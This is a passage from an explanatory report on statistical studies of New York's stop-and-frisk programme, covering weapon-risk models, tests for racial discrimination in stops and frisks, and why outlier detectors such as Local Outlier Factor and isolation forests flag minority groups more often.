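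The comparison with white people is limited because they made up only 4% of the weapon stops, or about 11,500 in the two test years. Few of those stops took place where officers stopped the most black people, so some of the estimates for "similarly situated" white people must rely on what officers found on white people elsewhere. The gap appears in nearly every area, which makes it hard to dismiss, but it doesn't show whether officers were prejudiced or honestly mistaken about who carries weapons.

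### The proposed stop rule

The model could also help officers decide whether to make a stop. In *Personalized Risk Assessments in the Criminal Justice System*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) propose that officers make a stop only if they would have made it without the model and the estimated chance of finding a weapon meets a threshold set by the city or the police department.

To see what this would have achieved, they ranked the 2011–2012 stops by how likely they seemed to turn up a weapon, then counted the weapons found. The hit rates in the last column are calculated using the overall rate of 3%.

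| Share of stops made | Share of weapons found | Approximate hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 58% | 17% |
| 50% | 87% | 5% |
| 58% | 90% | 5% |
| 100% | 100% | 3% |

Officers found half of the weapons in the best 6% of stops, though three in four people stopped in that group had none. They found the other half in the remaining 94% of stops, fewer than 2% of which produced a weapon. It is difficult to see how a police force could defend those stops as a way of finding weapons.

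The rule would also have reduced the racial disparity, but not removed it. Black people made up 61% of the weapon stops and 44% of the 10% the rule would have kept, still nearly twice their share of the city's population. The number of stops of black people would have fallen more sharply, from about 176,000 over the two years to about 13,000.

Officers improved without the model when they made fewer stops. In the last four months of 2013 they made 3,985 weapon stops, compared with 33,683 in the same months of 2012, and the hit rate rose from 3% to 11%. Goel and colleagues estimate that it would have reached 17% if officers had made the 3,985 stops that the model ranked highest. The actual rise was a little over half of the rise they estimate with the model.

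### A score that an officer can add up

An officer can't evaluate 7,705 variables during a stop, so Goel and colleagues built a simpler model. They kept only 18 of the reasons on the form, plus the precinct and the type of place, and required that no reason lower the estimated chance of finding a weapon. Thirteen of the 18 reasons, including "furtive movements", got a weight of zero. When they dropped the requirement, several reasons had negative weights, meaning that ticking them lowered the estimate.

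Five reasons remained. "Suspicious object" had a weight of 2.6, which multiplies the odds of a weapon by about 13. "Sights and sounds of criminal activity" had 0.8, "suspicious bulge" 0.6, and an ongoing investigation and a witness report 0.1 each. Rounding leaves three points for a suspicious object, one for sights and sounds, one for a bulge and none for the other two. The officer adds up the points and compares them with a threshold for the area:

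area threshold = T − precinct weight − place weight

T is a single cut-off for the whole city. Suppose it is 1, and an officer is patrolling a housing project where the precinct weight is −1.4 and the weight for public housing is −0.6. The threshold there is 1 + 1.4 + 0.6 = 3. The officer sees a man turn away and notices a bulge under his jacket, and would have ticked "furtive movements", "high crime area" and "suspicious bulge". The first two are worth nothing and the bulge is worth one point, so the officer should leave him alone. If the officer could also see a knife handle sticking out of his pocket, the suspicious object would bring the score to 4, and the officer could stop him. In a precinct with a threshold of 1, the bulge would have been enough. (The weights in this example are invented.)

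Using this simple score, police would have found half of the weapons with 8% of the stops, nearly as good as the full model's 6%. Finding 90% would have taken 66% of the stops, compared with 58% for the full model. Black people made up 49% of the people in the highest-scoring 10% of stops.

The area thresholds are highest in high-crime, mostly minority precincts, where officers would need more evidence to make a stop. In many parts of lower Manhattan the threshold is zero, so officers would carry on as before. The "high crime area" box had the opposite effect, because it treated the neighbourhood as an additional reason for suspicion. Officers in the high-threshold precincts had made a great many stops that found nothing. Perhaps a suspicious object was a weaker sign of a weapon there, or officers were quicker to call an object suspicious. A single threshold for the whole city did considerably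 worse than the area thresholds.

### Knives, and reasons written afterwards

Officers found a weapon in about 27,000 stops between 2008 and 2012. Of these stops, 77% turned up a knife and only 12% a gun. When Goel and colleagues fitted the model to guns alone, 95% of stops for suspected weapon possession had less than a 1% chance of finding a gun. Ranking still helped, since the 12% of stops the model ranked highest would have found most of the guns. In 2011, officers found about 800 guns in nearly 700,000 stops of all kinds, according to *Identifying and Measuring Excessive and Discriminatory Policing* (Chohlas-Wood, Gerchick and colleagues, 2022).

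The police could reply that the stops were also meant to deter people from carrying weapons. Frequent stops might do that, and a model that counts only the weapons found would miss the benefit. Goel and colleagues answer that officers gave suspicion of a weapon as the reason for these stops, and that an effective tactic can still be illegal. This seems legally right, but it doesn't establish how much deterrence the city would lose by making only 6% of the stops.

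A more serious problem is that officers filled in the forms after the stop, when they knew the result. In Almonor's case, the computerised form completed the next day recorded a suspicious bulge, although the officer had not ticked that box on the first form and later testified that he had seen no bulge. In their 2017 article, Goel and colleagues found no sign that officers did this widely, but they couldn't rule out that an officer who found no weapon might prefer to write "furtive movements", which sounds more believable than a bulge in that situation.

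After finding a knife, an officer may remember having seen a suspicious object. If this happened often, the model was partly using the result to predict the result. Testing it on later stops would not expose the problem, because officers filled in the forms for those stops the same way. The simple score is the most vulnerable, since a suspicious object accounts for three of its five points. An officer using the score on the street would have to judge the object before knowing what it was.

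Officers could also learn to report bulges they didn't see, because reporting one could get a stop allowed. In 2025 the court's monitor found stock descriptions of gun-shaped bulges, which suggests how easily this could happen.

### The people officers never stopped

The stop rule's first condition is that the officer would have made the stop anyway, because the records contain only people whom officers chose to stop. Those people may differ from other pedestrians in ways that no form records, such as how they reacted when they saw the police. The model's estimates therefore do not apply to pedestrians in general. They also might not hold if officers changed how they chose people to stop, and the model would then need refitting.

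The data may also miss weapons carried by people who were stopped but not frisked. The 2016 model counts every stop without a weapon find as a failure, even if the officer never frisked the person. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues avoided this by fitting their model only to 622,826 stops in which officers frisked someone, and the half of stops ranked most likely to turn up a weapon again accounted for nearly 90% of the weapons found. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) also uses only frisked people, with a different type of model, and reaches an AUC of 79%. So the ranking does not seem to depend on whether unfrisked people are included. But Chohlas-Wood and colleagues warn that officers may frisk people partly because of how they answer questions, which the form does not record, so a model fitted to frisked people may overestimate the risk from the others.

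A police force might still want to drop the first condition and let a model choose whom to stop. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, worked out what would happen if the force also tried to make the model fair. They fitted a model to New York's weapon stops and gave each racial group its own cut-off, so that the model targeted 11% of the innocent people in each group in the stop records. They then reweighted the records to match the population of each precinct and recalculated the rates.

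| Group | Innocent people wrongly targeted, in the stop records | In the city's population |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

Kallus and Zhou call the remaining gap residual unfairness, and it arises because the cut-offs depend on which innocent people the police happened to stop. Officers made many of their stops of black people in places where they rarely found anything, and the low risk scores of innocent people there pull down the cut-off that yields 11% for black people as a group. Black residents of other precincts get higher scores, so more than 11% of them are above the cut-off. The problem would disappear if the police had stopped a random sample of each group, even at very different rates.

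Kallus and Zhou calculated these percentages by assuming that residents of a precinct would show furtive movements, bulges and the other grounds for suspicion as often as people of the same race whom officers had stopped there. Few pedestrians show these signs, so a real system would flag a much smaller share of innocent people. The size of the gap between groups also depends on this assumption, but the mechanism that produces the gap does not.

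Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, reach a conclusion that looks like the opposite. They show that prejudice against black people in past searches can make a model more lenient towards them. Suppose that among black pedestrians who look identical on the form, half seem nervous and half seem calm. The nervous ones have a 5% chance of carrying a weapon and the calm ones 1%, but nobody records nervousness. An unprejudiced officer searches only the nervous half, while a prejudiced one searches everybody. A model fitted to the results would give these estimates for a black pedestrian:

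| What the model predicts | Officer searches the nervous half | Officer searches everybody |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon, among people searched | 5% | 3% |
| Whether the officer searches | 50% | 100% |
| A weapon found, counting people not searched as unarmed | 2.5% | 3% |

In the first row, prejudice lowers the score because the needless searches add unarmed people to the records, an effect Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal. In the other two rows, prejudice raises the score, and the model inherits the bias. The choice of what to predict therefore matters as much as the prejudice in the records. Arrest records resemble the third row, since a crime the police never looked for counts as no crime.

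They also tried this on New York's stop data from 2008 to 2013. They created artificial datasets in which black people made up between 80% and 95% of the searches, and withheld the officers' stated reasons from the model to simulate unrecorded clues. As the bias increased, the model placed fewer black people in the riskier half when it predicted contraband among those searched, and more when it predicted either of the other two outcomes.

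Bias reversal happens only if officers act on useful clues that the form omits and their prejudice consists of a lower bar for searching black people. They must also report what they find honestly, so the result fails if they plant evidence on black people or overlook it on white people. If the model has no access to race, the effect can go in either direction. Even when reversal happens, it only means that the model is more lenient toward black people than it would have been if trained on stops by unprejudiced officers, which does not show that the model is fair.

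The disagreement with Kallus and Zhou is narrower than it looks. They assume that officers act only on what the form records. Under that assumption, bias reversal does not occur, because extra searches no longer change the hit rate among people whose forms record the same details. They also measure a different outcome, which is how many innocent people in each group a model would flag across the whole city. Past prejudice could lower black people's scores while cut-offs drawn from the same records still flagged too many of them. Searching a random sample of pedestrians would show directly which effect is larger, but the Fourth Amendment generally forbids it.

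### Has any police force used the rule?

No police force appears to have adopted the simple score. Goel and colleagues thought in 2016 that police departments were unlikely to accept an opaque model, and in 2017 they wrote that they were not urging the NYPD to start making weapon stops "by the numbers". In 2022, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues still described a policy of making only the most promising stops as hypothetical. The score would no longer fit New York's form anyway, because the "suspicious bulge" box has been removed.

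Commanders could use the model more modestly, to find the kinds of stop that rarely succeed and mostly affect black and Hispanic people. In a hypothetical example from the 2017 article, commanders tell officers to make fewer stops for furtive movements in Brownsville because those stops rarely turn up weapons.

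## Do the disparities show racial discrimination?

In 2011 officers stopped black New Yorkers about eight times as often, per resident, as white New Yorkers. That gap could come from prejudice, from commanders sending more officers to black neighbourhoods, or from differences in how often people do things that would make any officer suspicious. Researchers have used the same stop forms to separate these explanations and have reached conflicting conclusions.

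They also mean different things by discrimination. The Fourteenth Amendment, on which the *Floyd* plaintiffs relied, forbids officials to act with a discriminatory purpose, which lawyers call disparate treatment. A practice has a disparate impact if it burdens one group without good justification, whatever the intent. US law bans disparate impact only in certain fields, such as employment and housing (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019, *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*). Economists also distinguish prejudice from statistical discrimination, in which an officer uses race as a clue to who is likely to have a weapon.

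Most of the tests check whether officers act on weaker evidence when the person is black or Hispanic. An officer who used race as an accurate clue could pass them. That would not make the practice legal, since Judge Scheindlin ruled that police may not target a racial group for appearing often among crime suspects.

### Benchmarks

A benchmark is an estimate of the racial mix that stops would have if officers were unbiased. The resident population is the easiest benchmark to obtain and the least useful, because police do not patrol every neighbourhood equally. *Analysis of Racial Disparities* (Ridgeway, 2007) gives an example with two precincts of 1,000 residents each. One is 90% non-white and has 100 officers, and the other is 30% non-white and has 20. If every officer makes the same number of stops and picks people at random in their precinct, 80% of the stops involve non-white people,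 compared with 60% of the residents.

Police officials preferred to compare stops with crime. In 1999 the commissioner, Howard Safir, said that the racial mix of stops reflected that of violent-crime suspects as victims described them. Gelman, Fagan and Kiss (2007), in *An Analysis of the New York City Police Department's "Stop-and-Frisk" Policy*, tested this kind of claim using stops from January 1998 to March 1999. Nobody knows how many crimes each group commits, so they used arrests in 1997 instead. For every 100 arrests of white people in 1997, officers stopped white people 124 times over the next 15 months. The figures were 154 for black people and 172 for Hispanic people.

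To compare groups within a precinct, they fitted a model to each group's stops:

expected stops = (15/12) × arrests in 1997 × e^(μ + α + β)

The fraction scales a year of arrests to 15 months. μ is the overall level, β adjusts for the precinct, and α is the effect of belonging to the group. A further random term allows for the remaining variation. If officers stopped each group in proportion to its arrests, α would be the same for every group. For suspected violent crime, in precincts where fewer than 10% of residents were black, α was 0.40 for black people and −0.53 for white people. Relative to arrests, officers therefore stopped black people e^0.93, or about 2.5, times as often as white people.

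Citywide, the ratio for black people was about 2.5 for violent crime and 1.8 for weapons. For Hispanic people, the ratios were 1.9 and 1.6. For suspected property and drug crimes, the gap between black and white people mostly disappeared or reversed.

Gelman and colleagues also found patterns suggesting that officers stopped people who seemed out of place, a form of anomaly detection. Stop rates were high for black people in the mostly white 19th Precinct and for white people in several Bronx precincts, where many of them had probably come to buy drugs. But these stops were fairly rare, so they cannot account for much of the citywide disparity.

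In 2007 the police department asked the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, to examine its stops, and the New York City Police Foundation paid for the work. Ridgeway, a RAND researcher, applied a version of the same model to stops in 2006, using arrests from 2005 as the benchmark, and then tried other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Stops of black people | Stops of Hispanic people |
|---|---|---|
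| Residents, adjusted for precinct | 50% more than expected | as expected |
| All arrests in 2005 | 1% fewer | 6% more |
| Descriptions of violent-crime suspects | 20–30% fewer | 5–10% more |

Whether officers appear to have stopped too many black people or too few depends on the benchmark. In the RAND results, officers stopped black people 8% more than weapon arrests would predict and white people 11% less, a ratio of about 1.2. Gelman and colleagues had found a ratio of 1.8 for 1998–99 with the same benchmark. Officers may have become more even-handed in the meantime, or arrests may have shifted towards the groups that officers were stopping, which would make the stops look proportionate.

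The main weakness of arrests as a benchmark is that the police make them. If bias led officers to both arrest and stop black people 50% more often than they should, the two excesses would cancel out and the comparison would show no disparity. Ridgeway acknowledges that the benchmark may hide bias for this reason.

Descriptions of suspects come mainly from victims, so they depend less on the police. In 2006, 69% of violent crimes had a suspect described as black, while 53% of stops were of black people. This comparison is fair only if suspects of every race are equally visible to officers. Ridgeway imagines a precinct with 40 black and 40 white suspects, in which half of the white suspects stay indoors or travel by car. If an unbiased officer there stops only people who match a description, 67% of those stopped will be black, although black people are half of the suspects.

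A bigger problem is that only 30% of stops in 2006 followed a call for service or a suspect description, and fewer than 10% led to an arrest or summons. Scheindlin rejected this benchmark in *Floyd* because the people stopped were overwhelmingly innocent. There is no reason to expect innocent pedestrians to have the same racial mix as violent criminals. Ridgeway himself calls every analysis based on such benchmarks questionable.

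### The outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed looking at the results of searches instead. If officers require the same evidence to search anyone, he reasoned, they should find contraband equally often in each group. A lower hit rate for one group suggests that officers search its members on weaker evidence. This test has a large advantage over benchmarks because researchers do not need to know what the officers saw.

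Gelman and colleagues report that in 1998–99 officers arrested 1 in 7.9 of the white people they stopped, 1 in 8.8 of the Hispanic people and 1 in 9.5 of the black people. In later stops for suspected weapon possession, the gap in how often officers found a weapon was much wider.

But hit rates can differ without any double standard. Suppose half of each group has a 5% chance of carrying contraband, the other half has a higher chance that differs between groups, and officers can tell the two halves apart.

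| Group | Chance in the lower-risk half | Chance in the higher-risk half | Whom officers search | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50% | Anyone above 10% | 50% |
| B | 5% | 20% | Anyone above 10% | 20% |
| C | 5% | 35% | Everyone | 20% |

Officers apply the same 10% threshold to groups A and B, yet the hit rates are 50% and 20%, so the outcome test would wrongly indicate discrimination against B. The hit rates for B and C are equal, so the test would indicate no discrimination, although officers search people in C who have a 5% chance of a hit and don't search people in B with the same chance.

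Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Borderline cases show how much suspicion officers require, but the hit rate is an average that also includes people far above that threshold. In the example, the most suspicious people in group A raise its hit rate without changing the threshold.

Whether this problem matters depends on how officers and offenders behave. In 2001 the economists John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd proposed a model in which it disappears. Police search whichever group is more likely to carry contraband, people in that group respond by carrying less, and in the end everyone of the same race is equally likely to be carrying it. The average person searched is then as likely to have contraband as the borderline one. The problem returns in other models, where people of the same race differ in how suspicious they look.

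Evidence from traffic stops is mixed. Abrams and Goonetilleke describe a study of Texas Highway Patrol troopers in which those who searched more drivers had about the same hit rate as those who searched fewer. That would make average hit rates a reasonable guide to borderline cases, at least for those troopers. A second study found that hit rates fell with more searching in Florida but rose for white and Hispanic drivers in Harris County, Texas.

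The hit itself must also be free of bias, and arrests may not be, because officers decide whom to arrest. Gelman and colleagues admit that their arrest figures could instead mean that officers arrested white people too readily. They don't believe this, but their data cannot rule it out, and they treat the hit rates only as supporting evidence.

### A finding of no bias

Coviello and Persico (2013) later applied the test to New York in *An Economic Analysis of Black-White Disparities in NYPD's Stop and Frisk Program*, using 2.6 million stops of black and white people from 2003 to 2011. Across the city, about 6% of stops ended in arrest, and the rate was a third of a percentage point lower for black people than for white people. Among stops within the same precinct, it was 0.4 points higher for black people. They concluded that officers were not biased against black people.

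Comparing arrest rates within precincts makes sense, because ignoring precincts can make officers look biased when they treat everyone alike. Suppose officers arrest 3% of the people they stop in the Bronx and 6% in the Financial District, whatever their race. If 90% of stops of black people take place in the Bronx and 90% of stops of white people in the Financial District, the overall arrest rates are 3.3% for black people and 5.7% for white people.

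The conclusion is less secure than the method because it depends on arrests. Within precincts, stops of black people were 1.8 percentage points less likely to end in a summons. If arrests and summonses count equally, these stops were roughly 1.4 points less productive, against an average of about 12%. This is in the same direction as the lower odds Fagan reported in *Floyd*. Coviello and Persico calculated that an arrest would have to be worth between four and five summonses for the two results to balance. They think officers plausibly value arrests at least that much, but they have no data on this.

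Goel and colleagues found that, even within the same precinct, white people stopped on suspicion of having a weapon were about twice as likely to have one. When a hit means an arrest, officers who arrest black people more readily after a stop would also raise the hit rate for black people. Coviello and Persico checked for this and found no significant racial difference in arrests for the same type of crime, but the officer also records the type of crime, which could bias the comparison.

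Infra-marginality is a problem here too, because groups can have equal arrest rates but face different thresholds, as B and C do. Gutman (2016) objects in *Stop and Frisk Redux* that although arrest rates are similar overall, they are lower for non-white pedestrians in some parts of the data.

The result also leaves out decisions made above the level of the officer. It covers how officers chose among people within a precinct, so it is limited evidence about the programme as a whole. In 2011, precincts with a larger black share of the population had more stops per resident, with a correlation of 0.39, and fewer arrests per stop. Coviello and Persico don't call this bias, because extra policing brings residents both more protection and more stops, and it is unclear whether that favours a neighbourhood or burdens it.

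### Estimating the bar directly

Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, tried to avoid infra-marginality by estimating the bar itself. Their threshold test assumes that an officer sees each person's chance p of carrying a weapon and frisks anyone for whom p is above a threshold t. Each racial group in each precinct has its own threshold and its own spread of risk. The model then implies that

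frisk rate = Pr(p > t)

hit rate = average of p among people with p > t

Lowering the threshold raises the frisk rate and lowers the hit rate. In the example above, the hit rates are the same, but officers search half of group B and all of group C, which shows that the threshold is lower for C. The test uses both rates, and a computer looks for the thresholds and spreads of risk that best reproduce them in all the precincts at once.

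In a threshold test of 2.7 million stops from 2008 to 2012, the thresholds for frisking black and Hispanic people were consistently lower than for white people within the same precinct. The gap remained in separate analyses by year, time of day, age group and sex. When race was replaced with the day of the week, the thresholds were nearly the same, as they should be if the test does not produce false differences.

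Pierson and colleagues also estimated thresholds for making a stop, using about 723,000 stops for suspected weapon possession. This is harder, because officers do not record the people they pass by. The researchers used census data instead, assuming that officers were equally likely to meet any resident of a precinct. The estimated threshold was about 1% for black people, 2% for Hispanic people and 6% for white people. Halving or doubling the assumed white share of pedestrians in each precinct barely changed the thresholds, because hit rates differed so much between groups.

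The test has weaknesses too. Two rates cannot determine both the threshold and the full spread of risk, so the model has to assume a shape for the spread. Jung and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the test, point out that its results therefore depend partly on the assumptions. The model also does not separate public housing from the surrounding streets. Officers appear to have applied a lower threshold to everyone in public housing, so some of the gap between 1% and 6% probably reflects where in the precinct they made the stops. That effect would have to be very large to explain the whole sixfold difference.

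### What should a fair comparison hold constant?

Another approach is to compare how officers treated people in similar circumstances. Ridgeway did this for frisks in 2006. Officers frisked 45% of the black people they stopped and 29% of the white people. When he gave more weight to white people stopped at times, in places and for reasons typical of stops of black people, the rates were 46% for black people and 42% for white people. He concluded that the raw figures exaggerated the disparity and that the department did not need large-scale restructuring.

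Jung and colleagues argue that this kind of comparison can hold too much constant, an error called included-variable bias. Their example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about an employer that required a high school diploma for better jobs. The rule excluded many black workers and had little to do with how well people did the work. A study that compared only workers with the same education would show a smaller racial gap and hide the effect of the rule that caused it.

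Officers ticked "furtive movements" on stop forms more often for black people, although it was a poor sign of a weapon. Comparing only people with the same boxes ticked could hide part of the racial disparity. But leaving out clues that do help predict a weapon is also a mistake, because officers may have had good reason to act on them.

Their solution, risk-adjusted regression, controls only for how likely each person was to have a weapon. First they fitted a model to the frisks of 2008 and 2009, using everything on the form, to estimate that risk. They then estimated the risk for each of about 1.2 million people stopped in 2010 and 2011, and fitted

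log-odds of a frisk = θ + g(risk)

where θ is the effect of the person's race and g is a curve that lets the chance of a frisk change with risk. The results are odds compared with white people, so 2.0 means twice the odds of a frisk.

| What the comparison holds constant | Black people | Hispanic people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Risk of having a weapon | 2.0 | 1.9 |
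| Risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Ridgeway's figures of 46% and 42% also give an odds ratio of about 1.2. The two studies therefore find a similar disparity after controlling for nearly everything on the form, but they differ on whether everything on the form can justify a disparity. Adjusting for risk widens the raw gap because the white people officers stopped were more likely to have a weapon, at 2.7% compared with 1.5% for black people.

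Officers may have noticed things they did not write down. To test how much this could matter, Jung and colleagues assumed an unrecorded clue that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. A disparity remained for both groups. Officers also paid little attention to risk in general, and frisked even the people least likely to be armed more than 40% of the time.

None of this shows that the officers were thinking about race. Jung and colleagues simulated officers who followed the real pattern of frisks but ignored race, and the risk-adjusted odds were still 1.6 for black people and 1.7 for Hispanic people. Much of the real disparity could therefore come from officers acting on clues that are weak evidence of a weapon and that they associate more often with black and Hispanic people. That is a disparate impact, but the *Floyd* plaintiffs had to prove more than disparate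 impact.

### The people officers saw and did not stop

All the studies of frisks start from people whom officers had already stopped. In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020), the political scientists Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo showed that this can hide discrimination, because bias in choosing whom to stop changes who is in the records.

Suppose officers see 500 black and 500 white people, and in each group 100 behave very suspiciously and 400 only slightly so. They stop everyone who behaves very suspiciously, as well as 200 of the slightly suspicious black people but none of the slightly suspicious white people. Of those stopped, they frisk 80% of the very suspicious and 20% of the slightly suspicious, regardless of race.

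| | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | 500 | 500 |
| Stopped | 300 | 100 |
| Frisked | 120 | 80 |
| Frisked, as a share of those stopped | 40% | 80% |
| Frisked, as a share of those seen | 24% | 16% |

Officers appear harsher toward white people in the stop records. If a researcher also knew how suspicious each person had been, the frisk decisions would look entirely fair. But black people were 50% more likely to be frisked, and the whole difference comes from stops that officers would not have made if the person had been white.

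Knox and colleagues worked out how large the error can be and reanalysed published findings on police behaviour. They found that the usual method can severely underestimate bias or miss it altogether. Ridgeway's matched frisks therefore offer less reassurance, and the odds in Jung's table may be too low for the encounter as a whole.

Stop records leave out the people officers see but don't stop. Counting everyone officers see would fill this gap, but it is expensive. New York's reports of lower-level encounters now cover some of the missing people, but officers still don't record anyone they look at and leave alone.

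### Outlier detection turned on officers

Citywide averages might not reveal whether a few officers were responsible for the disparities. Ridgeway therefore compared each officer with colleagues who worked in similar conditions, a method he calls internal benchmarking. This amounts to outlier detection on officers. He later published a version of the method with the criminologist John MacDonald.

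One Brooklyn officer made 392 stops in 2006, and 83% of the people were black. Ridgeway assembled 3,676 stops by other officers, weighted to match on date, time, exact location, assignment, uniform and whether a radio call had prompted the stop. In those, 78% of the people were black. He measured how far apart the two shares were with

z = (officer's share − colleagues' share) / standard error

The standard error is the typical gap that chance would produce with that many stops. For this officer z is about 2.5, which would normally count as strong evidence of a difference, but among 2,756 officers with no real differences, about 63 would score above 2 by chance. Ridgeway therefore flagged only officers with at least an even chance of being true outliers, which meant a z of at least about 5 for stops of black people and 4 for stops of Hispanic people.

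About 3,000 officers had made more than 50 stops, and he found good comparisons for 2,756 of them. He flagged 15 of these officers (0.5%), five for stopping too many black people and ten for stopping too many Hispanic people. Six of the 15 worked in Queens South, where officers made only 12% of the city's stops. Another nine officers stopped far fewer black people than their colleagues did.

A flag is a reason to look into an officer's stops, and some flags will have innocent explanations. For instance, a Spanish-speaking officer may take over whenever a partner stops someone who speaks Spanish, and then fill in the form. The absence of a flag is even less informative, because the method compares officers with their colleagues. If all the officers in a precinct were equally biased, none would stand out. The analysis also excluded 15,855 officers, most of them because they had made too few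 stops. Together, the excluded officers made almost half of all stops.

The department's plan to look for "outlier commands" has the same limitation. It may find precincts that are worse than the others, but it cannot show whether the usual level of disparity is acceptable.

### Traffic stops across the country

The Stanford Open Policing Project is the largest collection of American stop records. In 2020 its researchers, including Pierson and Goel, published an analysis of nearly 100 million traffic stops. One of their tests relies on officers being less able to see a driver's race after dark. They compared stops at the same time of evening in different seasons, some in daylight and some after dark, so that the mix of drivers would be similar. Black drivers made up a smaller share of the stops after dark, which suggests that some officers took race into account when they could see it.

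This test has limits because street lighting may let officers see the driver after dark, and people may drive differently then. The researchers also found that, after a stop, officers searched black and Hispanic drivers on less evidence than white drivers. This difference remained in states that had legalised recreational marijuana, even though searches of all groups fell there.

These results make it less likely that New York was exceptional, but Abrams and Goonetilleke note that the data cover only traffic stops, most of them by state highway patrols.

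### Where the tests agree

The evidence is most consistent on frisks. In New York, black people had higher odds of being frisked than comparable white people in every analysis. The odds ratio ranged from 1.2 with the most extensive controls to 2.0 after adjusting for risk. The dispute is about how much of the gap officers could justify.

The tests conflict more on stops, largely because they count different things. When a hit means finding a weapon, both the hit rates within precincts and the estimated thresholds suggest that officers stopped black and Hispanic people on less suspicion. When it means an arrest, the results are nearly equal across groups. Ridgeway's matched comparison is an exception to the weapons pattern, since frisks found 7 weapons per 1,000 for black people and 8 for similar white people, a difference that could be chance. But he also matched people on the reason for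 the stop, which may hide some of any discrimination the test is meant to detect. Officers clearly stopped fewer black people than expected only when stops are compared with suspect descriptions, which are a poor guide to a mostly innocent population.

Comparing stops within precincts halved the gap in weapon hit rates and reversed the small gap in arrests, but it widened the gap that Gelman and colleagues found in stops relative to arrests. Holding the precinct constant is right for judging an individual officer but less suitable for judging the department, because commanders decided which neighbourhoods would get the most stops.

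None of the tests measures motive. Gelman and colleagues write that their results do not necessarily mean the police acted unfairly, and Jung and colleagues note that a claim under the Fourteenth Amendment usually needs evidence beyond statistics. In *Floyd*, that evidence included commanders' talk of "the right people."

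## Why do outlier detectors flag minority groups more often?

An officer may stop too many black people out of prejudice, but an outlier detector can flag one group far more often than another without any prejudice, even when nobody in either group has done anything wrong.

Suppose a detector screens 1,000 law-abiding people, 900 from a large group and 100 from a small one, using one harmless feature, such as how late in the evening they usually travel. On a suitable scale, the feature averages 0 in the large group and 3 in the small one, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from a group's average) of 1 in both. The detector pools everyone and flags anybody more than two pooled standard deviations from the pooled average.

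| | 900 and 100 people | 500 and 500 people |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Pooled standard deviation | 1.35 | 1.80 |
| Flags everyone below | −2.39 | −2.11 |
| Flags everyone above | 2.99 | 5.11 |
| Flag rate, group averaging 0 | 1% | 1.8% |
| Flag rate, group averaging 3 | 50% | 1.8% |

With 900 people in the first group and 100 in the second, the detector flags about 9 of the first and 50 of the second, without using any information about guilt. The first group pulls the pooled average towards its own, and the upper cut-off ends up almost exactly at the second group's average. If the groups are the same size, the pooled average lies midway between theirs and the pooled standard deviation is larger. The upper cut-off is then well above the second group's average, and the lower one is slightly closer to the first group's.

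The gap depends on the feature being a proxy for group membership. If its average and spread were the same in both groups, the detector would flag 4.6% of each, whatever their sizes. A difference in spread alone can create a gap. If two groups of 500 have the same average but standard deviations of 1 and 2, the detector flags 0.2% of the first group and 11% of the second.

### Local Outlier Factor

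Real detectors combine many features, and they differ in how they define unusual. Local Outlier Factor (LOF), which Markus Breunig and colleagues published in 2000, compares each record with the records most like it. Deepak P and Abraham call it arguably the most popular method of outlier detection. The analyst chooses a number of neighbours, k, and a way of measuring the distance between two records. The calculation then has these steps:

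k-distance(x) = distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour

reach(x, y) = the larger of k-distance(y) and the distance from x to y

density(x) = 1 / (average reach from x to its k nearest neighbours)

LOF(x) = (average density of x's k nearest neighbours) / density(x)

A score near 1 means a record's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours', while a score well above 1 means they are much emptier. The second step keeps the density from fluctuating sharply when two records are very close.

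Suppose five drivers pass a camera at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 12 o'clock, and the local outlier factor (LOF) compares each driver with the two nearest neighbours (k = 2). The noon driver's nearest neighbours passed at 8 and 7, which are 4 and 5 hours away, so the average reachability distance is 4.5 and the density is 1/4.5, or 0.22. Each of those neighbours has an average reachability distance of 1.5 and a density of 0.67. The noon driver's LOF is therefore 0.67/0.22, or 3. The four morning drivers each have an LOF of 1.

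Group size matters because the analyst fixes k, the number of neighbours, in advance. If two more drivers pass at 13:00 and 14:00 and k is 3, each of the three later drivers has only two others nearby. Their third neighbour is a morning driver, which lowers their density. All three score 1.4, while no morning driver scores above 1.1. If a fourth driver passes at 15:00, the two groups become mirror images and get the same scores.

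Proxies for group membership affect outlier scores through the distance measure. Deepak P and Abraham imagine a dataset that is 75% men, with a distance that tends to place people of the same sex close together. A woman will have more neighbours of the other sex than an equally unusual man, so her neighbours will be further away and her score higher. The distance can also make a minority group less likely to be flagged. If analysts tune it to treat the main groups alike and forget a small one, that group's members may end up packed together, and LOF won't flag them as unusual.

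### Isolation forests and autoencoders

An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a record from all the others. The algorithm picks a feature at random, picks a cut-off at random between that feature's lowest and highest values, and splits the records in two. It repeats this within each part until every record is alone or the splitting reaches a set limit, and it builds many such trees. *Autoencoders for strategic decision support* (2020) gives the score as

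score(x) = 2^(−average number of cuts to isolate x / c)

where c adjusts for the number of records. A record that needs the expected number of cuts scores 0.5, and one that needs very few scores close to 1. Among the first five drivers, the first cut falls somewhere in the seven hours between 5 and 12 o'clock. It isolates the noon driver with a probability of 4/7, or 57%, and the 5 o'clock driver with a probability of 1/7.

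*Signatures to help interpretability of anomalies* (2025) describes anomalies as lying in "underdense regions" of the data. A group whose members are spread thinly occupies such a region, so a random cut is more likely to fall between them. Proxies for group membership make this worse for a small group, since one cut on a proxy can separate the whole group from everyone else. After that, isolating an average member takes roughly 8 more cuts in a group of 100 and about 13 in a group of 900.

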